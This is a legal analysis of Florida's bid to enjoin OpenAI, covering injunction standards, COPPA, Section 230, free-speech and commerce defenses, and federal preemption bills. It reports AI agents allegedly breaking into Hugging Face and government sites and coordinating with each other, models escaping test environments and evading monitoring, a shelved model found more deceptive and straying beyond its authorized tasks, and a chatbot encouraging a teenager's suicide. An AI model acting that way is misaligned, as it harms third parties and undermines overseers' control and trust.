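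Florida's request is conditional. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces part of an Ars Technica report, quotes the condition as "third-party approved safety guardrails". OpenAI could keep building models if a third party approved its safeguards, so the length of any halt would depend on how long approval took.

The limits on how ChatGPT talks to users would be difficult to enforce. A judge could easily check whether a chatbot calls itself "I", but a chatbot that avoids the word can still flatter a lonely teenager. Prolonging a conversation is harder to define, since a follow-up question may both keep someone talking and help them.

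### Incidents with OpenAI's agents

Florida bases much of its case for urgency on OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating computers themselves. The state cites a breach of the AI model host Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites, Stan reports. It also cites an agent's access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. In a video about the motion, Uthmeier said agents had coordinated with each other to break into Hugging Face.

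The state also relies on an Axios report from two days earlier. According to Walker and Lotz, the report found that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, such as models escaping test environments or trying to avoid monitoring. But the incidents vary in severity, and most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total also includes Anthropic's models, so it does not show how often OpenAI's safeguards failed.

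OpenAI's own accounts of the incidents are probably Florida's best evidence. Florida's hearsay rule has an exception for a party's own statements, so the state can use the company's admissions against it. A news article is much weaker proof of the events it reports, and Florida may need witnesses or internal records to support the larger figure.

Florida again accuses OpenAI of collecting young children's data without consent. It also quotes researchers whose first reaction to testing ChatGPT was "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said this in August 2025, after his researchers had posed as 13-year-olds. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, so Florida needs newer evidence to show what children encounter now.

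### Using OpenAI's warnings against it

Florida argues that the defendants have publicly endorsed the restraint it wants. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote, according to Stan. The line alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down".

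Florida quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. He saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The state also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Slashdot also cites two calls for mandatory slowdowns in work on the most advanced models, should they prove necessary: the OpenAI essay "An Alien Mind" and an open letter by 1,300 people who work in the AI industry.

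These statements make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss Florida's fears as science fiction. But OpenAI could support a slowdown that binds every developer and still fight the motion without contradicting itself, because a developer that stops alone may lose ground to less careful competitors without making anyone safer.

The warnings also complicate the charge of deception, because Florida accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's dangers while arguing that the company openly concedes an "existential risk" to humankind. Both could be true, since a parent who has read about human extinction may still not know how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager. Florida would have to keep the two dangers separate, because OpenAI's admission of a risk to humankind does not prove that it concealed the risk to users.

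### The legal test for a temporary injunction

Florida courts treat a temporary injunction as an extraordinary remedy because it restrains a defendant who has not yet lost. A plaintiff must normally show four things:

- a substantial likelihood of winning the case
- a likelihood of irreparable harm without the order
- the lack of an adequate legal remedy, such as money
- a benefit to the public interest

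Failing on one of these can be enough to lose. In May 2026, a federal judge in Florida denied an injunction to Horseplay Inflatables, which had sued, partly under FDUTPA, over a similar trade name. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the company had shown neither a substantial likelihood of success nor irreparable harm.

A state agency can face a lighter test. Florida appeals courts have held, often in zoning and local code disputes, that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, they presume irreparable harm and disregard the possibility of another legal remedy. They reason that legislators have already decided that the conduct harms the public. FDUTPA supports a similar approach because it lets the attorney general sue to stop anyone who "has violated, is violating, or is otherwise likely to violate" it and does not mention irreparable harm.

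Uthmeier's office would therefore have a good argument that it needs to prove only likely success and a benefit to the public. OpenAI could answer that the presumption suits a clear breach of a specific rule, such as building a shop on land zoned for houses. Here the parties disagree about whether OpenAI's conduct is unfair, and the legislature has made no decision about training AI models. That objection is much stronger against the request about new models than against the request about children's data.

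A judge can also excuse the state from posting a bond, which a private plaintiff must usually do to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Without that exception, the cost of insuring OpenAI against a long halt could alone have ended the request.

### Applying the test to minors

Florida's strongest request concerns data from children under 13. The order it seeks would mostly repeat COPPA's requirements, and a judge could find the state likely to win on this point if it has good records of children giving their ages in conversations.

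Excluding every minor from ChatGPT is harder to justify. COPPA does not cover teenagers, so Florida would have to rely on its unfairness claim. A judge weighing harm against benefit would have to consider that a total ban would also stop teenagers from using ChatGPT for homework or programming. The ban would override parents who had considered the risks and approved, although DeSantis had based his case for AI regulation partly on parental rights. OpenAI can also argue that a judge should not impose a stricter rule than the one legislators twice failed to pass. Florida would answer that the bill's failure left FDUTPA in force.

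OpenAI told NPR in June that it had "built safety for minors directly into our products", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A judge could treat those measures as a reason to order specific improvements instead of a ban.

Irreparable harm is easier to show for children than for most consumers, because money cannot reverse a suicide and a child cannot easily retrieve private information once a company has collected it. Florida's timing is a weakness, since it waited almost four months after suing to ask for emergency-style protection. OpenAI could cite the Minnesota case, in which Judge Frank counted xAI's delay against the company. Florida would reply that its case spent about ten weeks of that time in federal court, although the state could have asked for an injunction before the removal or asked Cannon for one. The delay matters less if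 the judge presumes irreparable harm.

The public interest also favors some protection for children. But OpenAI cannot exclude minors without finding out which users are minors, so it would probably have to check the ages of adults in Florida too. The free-speech objections that affected Florida's case against Snap could also arise here. To avoid both problems, a judge could require parental consent for children under 13 and leave the treatment of older teenagers for trial.

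### Applying the test to new models

A more basic problem is that it is unclear which of Florida's claims a halt on new models would enforce. FDUTPA covers unfair and deceptive conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. A company that trains a model on its own computers is not yet doing any of these. Florida can argue that training is the first step toward selling the model, but the statute covers selling a model much more clearly than training one.

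The negligence and product liability claims do not help Florida much either, because they concern harm from ChatGPT, and a model that has not been built has not injured anyone. A judge might also refuse an interim order on matters outside the June complaint, and Florida would then have to amend the complaint to add the agents' intrusions.

This helps explain why the state relies on public nuisance. Slashdot reports that Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" in the motion. A nuisance claim concerns danger to the community, so it does not depend on a sale. A Florida statute lets the attorney general sue to stop a nuisance and lets a judge grant a temporary injunction, but it mainly covers the buildings and land where a nuisance takes place. Applying it to software research would greatly extend the law. An Australian health portal also has no obvious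 connection to public safety in Highlands County.

The harm Florida describes here is much greater than in its request about minors, but less certain. The state wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. A judge can act before a disaster happens, but usually only with strong proof that it is likely. Christiano's "meaningful risk" may be a low probability that deserves attention because so much is at stake. A legislature could sensibly act on such a risk, but a court asked to presume or infer harm before trial would be less comfortable granting an injunction because of it.

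The agents' intrusions are firmer evidence for Florida because they have already happened and show that OpenAI's controls have failed in practice. Florida would still have to show that Floridians face a similar danger before trial and that outside approval of the guardrails would reduce it.

A judge would also have to decide who could approve the guardrails and how safe they had to be, because a Florida injunction must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. The judge would need to define "development" too, since OpenAI may retrain a model to make it more capable or to fix dangerous behavior, and a badly written order could stop both.

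The state can argue that an order would serve the public interest because a delay would do little harm compared with a catastrophe. OpenAI can answer that its competitors would keep developing models, including Anthropic, whose models have caused similar concerns. The judge has to weigh the order's effects independently, so the Florida Attorney General's Office cannot settle the question by declaring that its suit serves the public. On this record, the request to halt development looks considerably weaker than the request about minors, and far weaker than the narrow part of that request about young children's data.

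### Why the halt conflicts most with federal policy

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but a Florida judge who has jurisdiction over a company can order it to change what it does elsewhere. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt and fine it. The company has too many customers in Florida to ignore that threat. A halt to development would affect customers everywhere, unlike the ban on minors, which would apply only in Florida.

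The judge would in effect set national policy, though only voters in Highlands and two neighboring counties elect the judges of the Tenth Judicial Circuit. Florida could answer that OpenAI's executives also make decisions for the whole country without being elected, and that a dangerous AI agent can reach Florida from a computer anywhere. This is a fair reply, but it supports federal regulation at least as well as regulation by one county's court.

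In March, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, and such an order would be almost exactly that kind of regulation. Constitutional limits on a state's power outside its borders could give OpenAI a separate defense. The order would also overlap with a Senate draft that would let the federal government block models.

Neither the White House's recommendations nor Trump's order binds the judge, who would need another legal ground to refuse Florida's request. The state-law claim is weak, which may give the judge that ground before any federal question comes up.

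Florida could reduce the conflict by requesting a narrower order that kept OpenAI from releasing new models in Florida until an independent group had tested them. This order would not affect customers elsewhere, and it would fit FDUTPA better because offering a model to the public is clearly commerce. But it would not stop an agent from breaking into a computer system while OpenAI was still testing the agent, which is the kind of danger Florida's evidence about agents suggests.

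### OpenAI's reply and GPT-6.1 Astra

Responding on the day of the motion, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Axios that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". He also pointed to OpenAI's decision, announced the previous Friday, to pause training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*).

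News also came out that day that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the decision to the model's results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

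Florida can argue from this decision that OpenAI's own tests confirm it builds dangerous models, while OpenAI can argue that its safeguards worked because the public never received the model. The pause in training helps OpenAI more directly, since a judge has less reason to order a halt that is already under way. But OpenAI paused voluntarily and could resume, so Florida still has a reason to want an order.

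According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than two months after Florida filed its motion. The release makes it harder for OpenAI to cite the September pause as proof that no order is needed, though it does not show that the new model was unsafe.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks the case, listed the motion as "under deliberation" on November 18 and recorded no later event. OpenAI may have filed an opposition, and the court may have held a routine hearing, without attracting attention. An order stopping OpenAI from building models would have been major news, so the judge had almost certainly not granted one by early December. The losing side can appeal the eventual ruling right away, because Florida allows immediate appeals of orders that grant or deny an injunction.

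## Whether existing federal law blocks Florida's claims

Judge Cannon found no complete preemption, as Mealey's reported, but OpenAI can still raise ordinary federal defenses in Highlands County. Of the four plausible defenses, two rest on COPPA and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The other two rest on the Constitution, which limits state power over speech and interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law.

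Congress wrote both statutes in the 1990s, so the judge will have to apply them to a technology that legislators had never seen. Only the US Supreme Court and Florida's appellate courts can bind a Florida trial judge. Most of the rulings closest to this case come from lower federal courts, and the judge may follow or disregard those rulings.

### COPPA and children's data

COPPA bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same activities under the federal act. OpenAI can argue that "treatment" covers enforcement as well as rules. COPPA's provision for state attorneys general to sue in federal court allows injunctions, compensation and other appropriate relief, but does not mention civil penalties. Florida is suing outside that provision for up to $10,000 per violation. Even if the state asks OpenAI to do only what COPPA already requires, it would punish violations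 in a way Congress did not choose.

Google lost a similar argument in Jones v. Google, the leading case. Children, suing through their guardians, accused the company of using "persistent identifiers" such as IP addresses to track them on YouTube without parental consent. Individuals cannot sue under COPPA, so the children relied on the laws of six states. A district judge dismissed the case as preempted, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed.

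In *Jones v. Google, LLC*, McKeown (2023) wrote for the panel that a state law is inconsistent only if it contradicts the federal rules or obstructs their purpose. A state law that duplicates or supplements those rules does neither. If COPPA displaced every state claim about children's online privacy, the word "inconsistent" would be pointless. She also rejected Google's reading of "treatment", because Congress would hardly have preserved state rules that match COPPA while abolishing every state remedy for breaking them. She cited a 1996 case from Florida, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law on medical devices did not stop the state from awarding damages for breaches of duties that paralleled federal requirements.

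The Ninth Circuit asked the FTC for its opinion, and the agency agreed with the panel. According to the FTC (2023), however, the court asked only about "fully stand-alone" state claims that were "not predicated on a claim under COPPA". Florida's Count IV depends on COPPA because it alleges that OpenAI broke Florida law "through their continued violation of COPPA". OpenAI can therefore argue that the Ninth Circuit left such a claim undecided.

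That distinction is fair but probably not enough. McKeown also relied on an earlier decision that a state claim does not fail just because it incorporates part of a federal law. A claim that copies COPPA's standard is less likely to contradict COPPA than one with its own standard. Florida's position is also better than the children's in one respect, because Congress gave state attorneys general a role in enforcing COPPA. Even the district judge who ruled for Google distinguished cases brought by attorneys general, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

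The FTC filed its brief in 2023, under President Biden, and the current commission could side with OpenAI. It would then have to explain why it now interprets the same, unchanged clause differently.

OpenAI has a better chance of blocking Florida's claims where they ask for more than COPPA does. For a general-audience service, COPPA requires actual knowledge that a user is a child, while FDUTPA allows penalties when a company "should have known" that its conduct was unfair. If the judge let Florida apply that looser standard to users' ages, OpenAI could owe penalties for collecting data that Congress chose not to restrict. Florida's complaint that ChatGPT lacks age verification has the same problem, because COPPA does not generally require such a service to check everyone's age. Florida would argue that a duty to check supplements COPPA, and OpenAI would argue that it contradicts COPPA. The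 Ninth Circuit's reasoning favors Florida, but its decision involved conduct that both sides agreed would violate COPPA, so the court did not have to decide how far beyond COPPA a state can go.

COPPA does little to help OpenAI against claims involving teenagers. The district judge in the Google case offered to let the suit continue with plaintiffs aged 13 to 16, because the act does not cover them. The defense also does not apply to most of the remaining allegations, such as those about product testing and safety warnings. Even if it fully succeeded, it would remove Count IV and weaken the age-verification claims but leave most of the suit in place.

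### Section 230 and text that a chatbot writes

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The statute also expressly bars state-law liability inconsistent with this rule. To use this defense, OpenAI would have to show that it runs an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the harmful content came from another person or company.

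When all three are true, Section 230 gives strong protection, and a Florida trial judge has to apply it. In Doe v. America Online (2001), a mother sued the internet company America Online for negligence because a man had used its chat rooms to market sexual images of her young son. The Florida Supreme Court held that Section 230 preempted her claims. If ChatGPT's answers count as other people's content, Florida's negligence claim would face the same obstacle.

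OpenAI could argue that existing federal law blocks Florida's claims. A model learns from text that other people wrote and answers only when a user prompts it, so on this view ChatGPT resembles a search engine, which selects and shortens material without becoming its author. The comparison is fairly good when ChatGPT looks something up on the web and quotes a page.

The Section 230 defense is much weaker when the chatbot writes something new. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT "generates unique responses" and makes unsolicited suggestions about self-harm and violence. A user's question may prompt such an answer, but the user did not write it. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that a roommate-matching site could be liable for discriminatory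 questions it had written, but not for what users typed in an open comment box. ChatGPT's answers look more like the site's questions than like the users' comments.

Neither the US Supreme Court nor the Florida Supreme Court has decided whether Section 230 covers text from a chatbot. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 oral argument that the law might not, because an AI system that generates content does more than select or organize it. Altman told a Senate committee the same year that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. Florida would surely quote his opinion, although it does not waive a legal defense.

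Several of Florida's claims would survive even if the Section 230 defense worked. The statute cannot protect OpenAI's advertisements, because OpenAI wrote them, or its collection of children's data, because that is not publishing. Claims about product features can also fall outside the statute. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed how fast a user was traveling, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The parents blamed the filter itself, not anything a user had posted. Florida could make a similar argument about ChatGPT's memory feature and missing age checks, though the argument is harder to make about a tendency to give bad advice.

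Section 230 is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's free-speech defense. If the company says that ChatGPT's answers are its own expression, it can't easily attribute them to someone else. In 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, used this reasoning against TikTok in a case about videos that its algorithm had recommended to a child. OpenAI could avoid the problem by relying on its users' right to receive information, but that argument would be narrower.

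### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits state courts as well as legislatures, so OpenAI can raise it against a damages award or an injunction. The amendment protects much dangerous and offensive speech, but not fraud, misleading advertising or incitement to imminent violence.

For that reason, the defense does little against Florida's deception claims. If OpenAI told parents something false about a product it was selling, it has no constitutional right to repeat the statement. A 1985 Supreme Court decision also allows states to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes would easily qualify, but one stating that it causes cognitive decline might not, because the science is disputed.

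On the claims about ChatGPT's answers, however, OpenAI argues in the Florida State suits that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. That position has support in older cases about publishers. In 1987 the Fifth Circuit threw out a verdict against *Hustler* magazine, whose article on a dangerous sexual practice had apparently led a 14-year-old to try it and die. The article described the practice but did not incite anyone to attempt it. A reference book that told readers when a campus was busiest would have at least as strong a defense.

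Unlike an article, a chatbot's answer is written for one person, after that person has revealed something about himself. Florida can argue that the gunman's questions, read together, showed what he was planning. The closest appellate support is a 1992 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. *Soldier of Fortune* magazine had printed a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder, and the court upheld damages because the advertisement itself should have alerted a careful publisher to the danger. But advertising gets less protection than ordinary speech, and someone at the magazine could have read the advertisement before printing it, whereas no employee reads most ChatGPT conversations before the system answers.

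Garcia v. Character Technologies, the Florida federal case that let product claims against a chatbot company proceed, is also the closest ruling on chatbots and free speech. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes how a 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer III, exchanged romantic messages with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. When he asked what would happen if he told it he could "come home right now", it encouraged him. He shot himself moments later. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let his mother's negligence claim proceed as well as the product claims.

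Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, as it protects video games and films. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not ready to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She wanted an explanation of why words that a language model strings together should count as expression.

Florida can cite her ruling, but it is a weak precedent. Rinkerman notes that a judge who lets a claim go forward has not found that the alleged facts are true or that the claim will succeed. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Another judge could also find that reasoning unpersuasive. The Supreme Court has long protected readers and listeners as well as authors, and a person who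 reads an explanation of the tax code learns the same thing whether a human or a machine wrote it.

The Supreme Court has not resolved the point. In a 2024 case about social media laws in Florida and Texas, a majority indicated that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. The majority did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform that leaves the choices to AI is expressing anything. OpenAI can answer that it trains ChatGPT to follow written policies about what to say, and that those policies are human choices about content.

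The next ruling may come in the suits over the Florida State shooting. The widow of a man killed in the attack says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told the federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. OpenAI also argued for dismissal on other grounds. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it said in another filing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Those arguments concern ordinary Florida negligence law, so the judge could dismiss the suits without deciding the free speech question. No ruling on the motions had surfaced by early December 2026. A decision would not bind the Highlands County judge, but it would address the same shooting and the same software.

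Florida's request for a temporary injunction raises further speech problems. A ban on first-person language would regulate how ChatGPT expresses itself, even when nothing it writes is false. The proposed exclusion of minors would keep teenagers from a large amount of lawful information. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, but it relied on children having no right to see that material, and most of what teenagers ask ChatGPT about is not pornography. Requiring parental consent to collect younger children's data would be much easier to defend, because it limits what OpenAI collects without restricting the lawful subjects they can discuss.

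### Interstate commerce

To use the dormant Commerce Clause, OpenAI has to overcome National Pork Producers v. Ross, the 2023 Supreme Court decision on California's restrictions on pork sales. The challengers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The Court unanimously rejected that rule.

The justices disagreed about whether the Constitution forbids anything more than state laws that favor the state's own businesses. Under an older test, a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices wanted to keep some version of that test, and four of them thought the pork farmers had alleged a large enough burden to continue their case. The defense is therefore still available, but it is hard to win.

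It has almost no chance against penalties for conduct in Florida. FDUTPA applies equally to companies based inside and outside the state. If OpenAI misled parents in Tampa, or collected data from children there, Florida can punish it even though the company's engineers work in San Francisco. The size of the penalty could still be a problem. In 1996 the Supreme Court overturned a $2 million award against BMW in an Alabama case over a repainted car sold as new, partly because a state cannot punish a company for lawful conduct in other states in order to change the company's national policy. Florida can avoid this problem by counting only violations that involve users in Florida.

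An order on children's data should also be safe, although OpenAI has an argument from Florida's earlier suit against Meta. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the judge reasoned that COPPA compliance begins in the offices where a company writes its code, and that data collection happens almost simultaneously where the child is and where the data goes. OpenAI could quote this to argue that Florida wants to control work in California. But the judge was deciding only which federal district could hear a COPPA claim. She also placed the "receiving end" of the company's conduct wherever people use the platform, and Florida has an obvious interest in what happens there.

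The requested order over model development is far more vulnerable. California's pork law applied only to meat sold in California, so an Iowa farmer could leave his barn as it was and sell to the other 49 states. Florida framed its request around development, so the order could keep OpenAI from training a model in another state even if it stopped serving Floridians. In the pork case, the Court distinguished California's law from an Illinois law it had struck down in 1982, which regulated out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to Illinois. OpenAI has a connection to Florida, but training a model is not a transaction with anyone there.

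Florida can answer that danger also crosses borders. In 1907 Georgia won the right to an injunction against copper smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying its forests and crops. The case helps Florida show that a state need not wait for harm to arrive. But Georgia had evidence of actual damage, and it sued in the US Supreme Court, which can settle disputes that involve more than one state, rather than in one of its own county courts. If the Highlands County judge ordered a halt despite the weaknesses in Florida's own law, the commerce defense would probably be OpenAI's best federal ground for an appeal.

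### How federal policy could enter through FDUTPA

Federal law can affect Florida's consumer claims without displacing them, because two sections of FDUTPA refer to it. The first is section 501.204(2), the "great weight" rule, which covers federal interpretations only as they stood on July 1, 2017. A judge may find a later interpretation, such as the FTC's 2026 policy statement, persuasive but does not have to defer to it. Florida's legislature could move the date forward, as it has done before.

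The older federal interpretations may help OpenAI more than the new one. Florida alleges that the company's practices are "deeply immoral and unethical", but the FTC stopped treating immorality as a separate ground for unfairness in 1980. In 1994 Congress limited the agency to an injury test like the one in the 2014 Florida appeals decision that the state cites. OpenAI can argue that a judge who gives federal law great weight should apply only that test. If the judge agreed, Florida would still have a claim because it pleaded both versions, but it would have to prove injury and not just bad behavior. But the Florida Supreme Court quoted the older, broader wording in 2003, and a trial judge may feel bound by it.

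The second way federal law could block Florida's claims is through section 501.212(1), which exempts conduct that the law requires or "specifically" permits. The word "specifically" makes the exemption narrow. No federal statute expressly permits a company to offer a chatbot to children without checking their ages, and the lack of a federal prohibition does not count as permission. Federal officials have shown no sign of approving the practice either. Rinkerman notes that the FTC has opened an inquiry into how chatbots from seven companies may harm children and teenagers.

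The exemption could matter for small parts of the COPPA count. Amended COPPA rules took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. FDUTPA incorporates other consumer laws as they stood in 2017, so Florida relies on the older rules. The amended rules let a company record a child's voice without parental consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and then deletes it immediately. If OpenAI did that, it could claim that federal law specifically permits it, and the exemption has no 2017 cutoff. But Florida alleges that the company stores what users tell ChatGPT and uses it to improve the product, which the new exception would not cover.

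Both provisions apply only to the four FDUTPA counts. They do nothing for OpenAI on negligence, product liability or nuisance.

### The claims and the defenses compared

The third column of the table below lists what courts have decided in other cases. The last column is a prediction about only the federal defenses in this case. A claim that survives those defenses can still fail for lack of proof or under Florida law.

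| Claim or request | Main federal defenses | What courts have held | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data from children under 13 (Count IV) | COPPA | The Ninth Circuit let state claims proceed when they forbid the same conduct as COPPA | Likely to survive if Florida proves actual knowledge of users' ages |
| Deceptive advertising and fraud (Counts III and IX) | First Amendment | The Supreme Court gives misleading advertising no protection | Very likely to survive |
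| Unfair or unconscionable design, including missing age checks (Counts I and II) | COPPA, Section 230, First Amendment | The Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over Snapchat's speed filter; its Google ruling did not decide how far states may exceed COPPA | Likely to survive in part; a duty to verify ages is the most exposed |
| Negligence and product defects, where ChatGPT's answers caused the harm (Counts V to VIII) | Section 230, First Amendment | The Florida Supreme Court applied Section 230 to users' content; Conway declined to treat chatbot output as speech at an early stage | Section 230 probably fails; the First Amendment is a serious threat |
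| Public nuisance (Count X) | Section 230, First Amendment, interstate commerce | No controlling decision applies these defenses to a nuisance claim over a chatbot | Depends on whether Florida targets ChatGPT's features in the state or its answers and OpenAI's research |
| Civil penalties for conduct in Florida | Interstate commerce | The Supreme Court allows neutral state laws that affect business elsewhere, but not punishment for lawful conduct in other states | Very likely to survive if Florida counts only violations involving users in the state |
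| Order to halt new models | Interstate commerce, First Amendment | The Supreme Court upheld a limit on in-state pork sales, which left farmers free to sell elsewhere | Likely to fail |

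## What the bills in Congress would do to suits like Florida's

Unlike Trump, Congress can displace state AI laws. It first tried in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican leaders then tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. In November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the idea, according to *The Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McGuireWoods. Congress passed the defense bill without the ban.

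Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the 2025 ban would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". But the ban exempted generally applicable laws, so much of Florida's suit might have survived it. The main bills of 2026 would create federal safety rules, and most would limit the states in exchange. Each bill's effect on Florida's suit depends on a few words in its text.

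### The wording that decides a suit's fate

Some preemption clauses bar states from having certain "laws" or "regulations", while others bar any state "requirement". The Supreme Court reads clauses that say "requirement" more broadly.

In Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992), the family of a woman who died of lung cancer sued cigarette makers under New Jersey's common law. A 1969 federal statute barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in cigarette advertising. Six justices agreed that these words covered common-law duties, because a damages award can force a company to change as effectively as a regulation. The family therefore could not argue that the advertisements needed stronger warnings, but it could still argue that the companies had lied, because that claim relied on a general duty not to deceive. In 2008 the Court applied the same reasoning to Maine's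 consumer-protection statute in a suit over "light" cigarettes. Florida's deception claim under FDUTPA closely resembles the Maine claim.

Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002) involved narrower wording. A boat's propeller had killed the plaintiff's wife, and he sued the manufacturer for selling the engine without a guard. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules. The Court unanimously let the suit proceed, reasoning that "a law or regulation" naturally means a statute or rule, and that Congress would not have needed the word "regulation" if "law" already included every common-law duty. This reasoning would protect Florida's negligence and product-liability claims from a clause with similar wording, but not the four FDUTPA counts, because FDUTPA is a statute.

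For those counts, Florida needs a savings clause that exempts generally applicable law from preemption. Even with a good clause, a claim can still be blocked if it conflicts with a federal regulation. The federal auto-safety statute preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a Honda's missing airbag because of such a conflict.

Florida generally has four years to sue under FDUTPA, so even a three-year preemption could permanently limit its case. If a judge dismissed the suit and Florida had to file again three years later, it could be too late to punish much of the conduct in the complaint. A judge could avoid this by pausing the case instead of dismissing it.

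Finally, a new statute might not apply to cases that states have already filed. Courts presume that Congress does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless it says so clearly. In Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994), however, the Supreme Court said that applying a new law to an injunction is usually not retroactive, because an injunction governs future conduct. If Congress said nothing about pending cases, Florida could probably keep seeking penalties for what OpenAI did before the law passed, but the new law would apply to any order about the company's future conduct. OpenAI would reply that a state "enforces" its law every day it continues a lawsuit. Congress can settle the question in the statute, as it did in 2005 when it shielded gun makers from many suits over criminals' use of their guns and required judges to dismiss the pending ones.

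### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, three days after Florida sued, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted to collect comments before introducing a bill. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, hire licensed auditors and report serious safety incidents. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

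The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would let states keep laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The law firm McGuireWoods advises companies that product-liability and consumer-protection claims would therefore continue. On that reading, nearly all of Florida's suit would survive.

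The draft is less clear about state laws written for chatbots. According to Bullock, it defines "development" as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing its training goals, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. He expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. He cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban effectively regulated them. Bullock argues that a child-safety law for chatbots might likewise fail if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

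Another law firm, DLA Piper, disagrees. Its analysis, *US Federal*, concludes that the draft would not affect laws on companion bots. The dispute matters more for Florida's failed AI Bill of Rights than for its lawsuit. A company can ask for a parent's consent without changing its model, but it might have to retrain the model to stop it from producing material harmful to minors.

Florida's request to halt new models directly concerns development, but the state would have two good arguments from the draft's text. The draft forbids a "law or regulation", and under Sprietsma a judge's order may be neither. The draft also preserves common-law remedies, which include injunctions against public nuisances. OpenAI would answer that Congress cannot have meant to stop Florida's legislature from regulating development while letting one of its judges do so. The case would be close, because Florida has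 the better argument from the text but OpenAI has the better one about what the sponsors wanted.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill based on the draft's safety provisions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. They had dropped the broad ban on regulating development. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

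- disclosing information about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and approvals that concern those risks
- reporting safety incidents to governments

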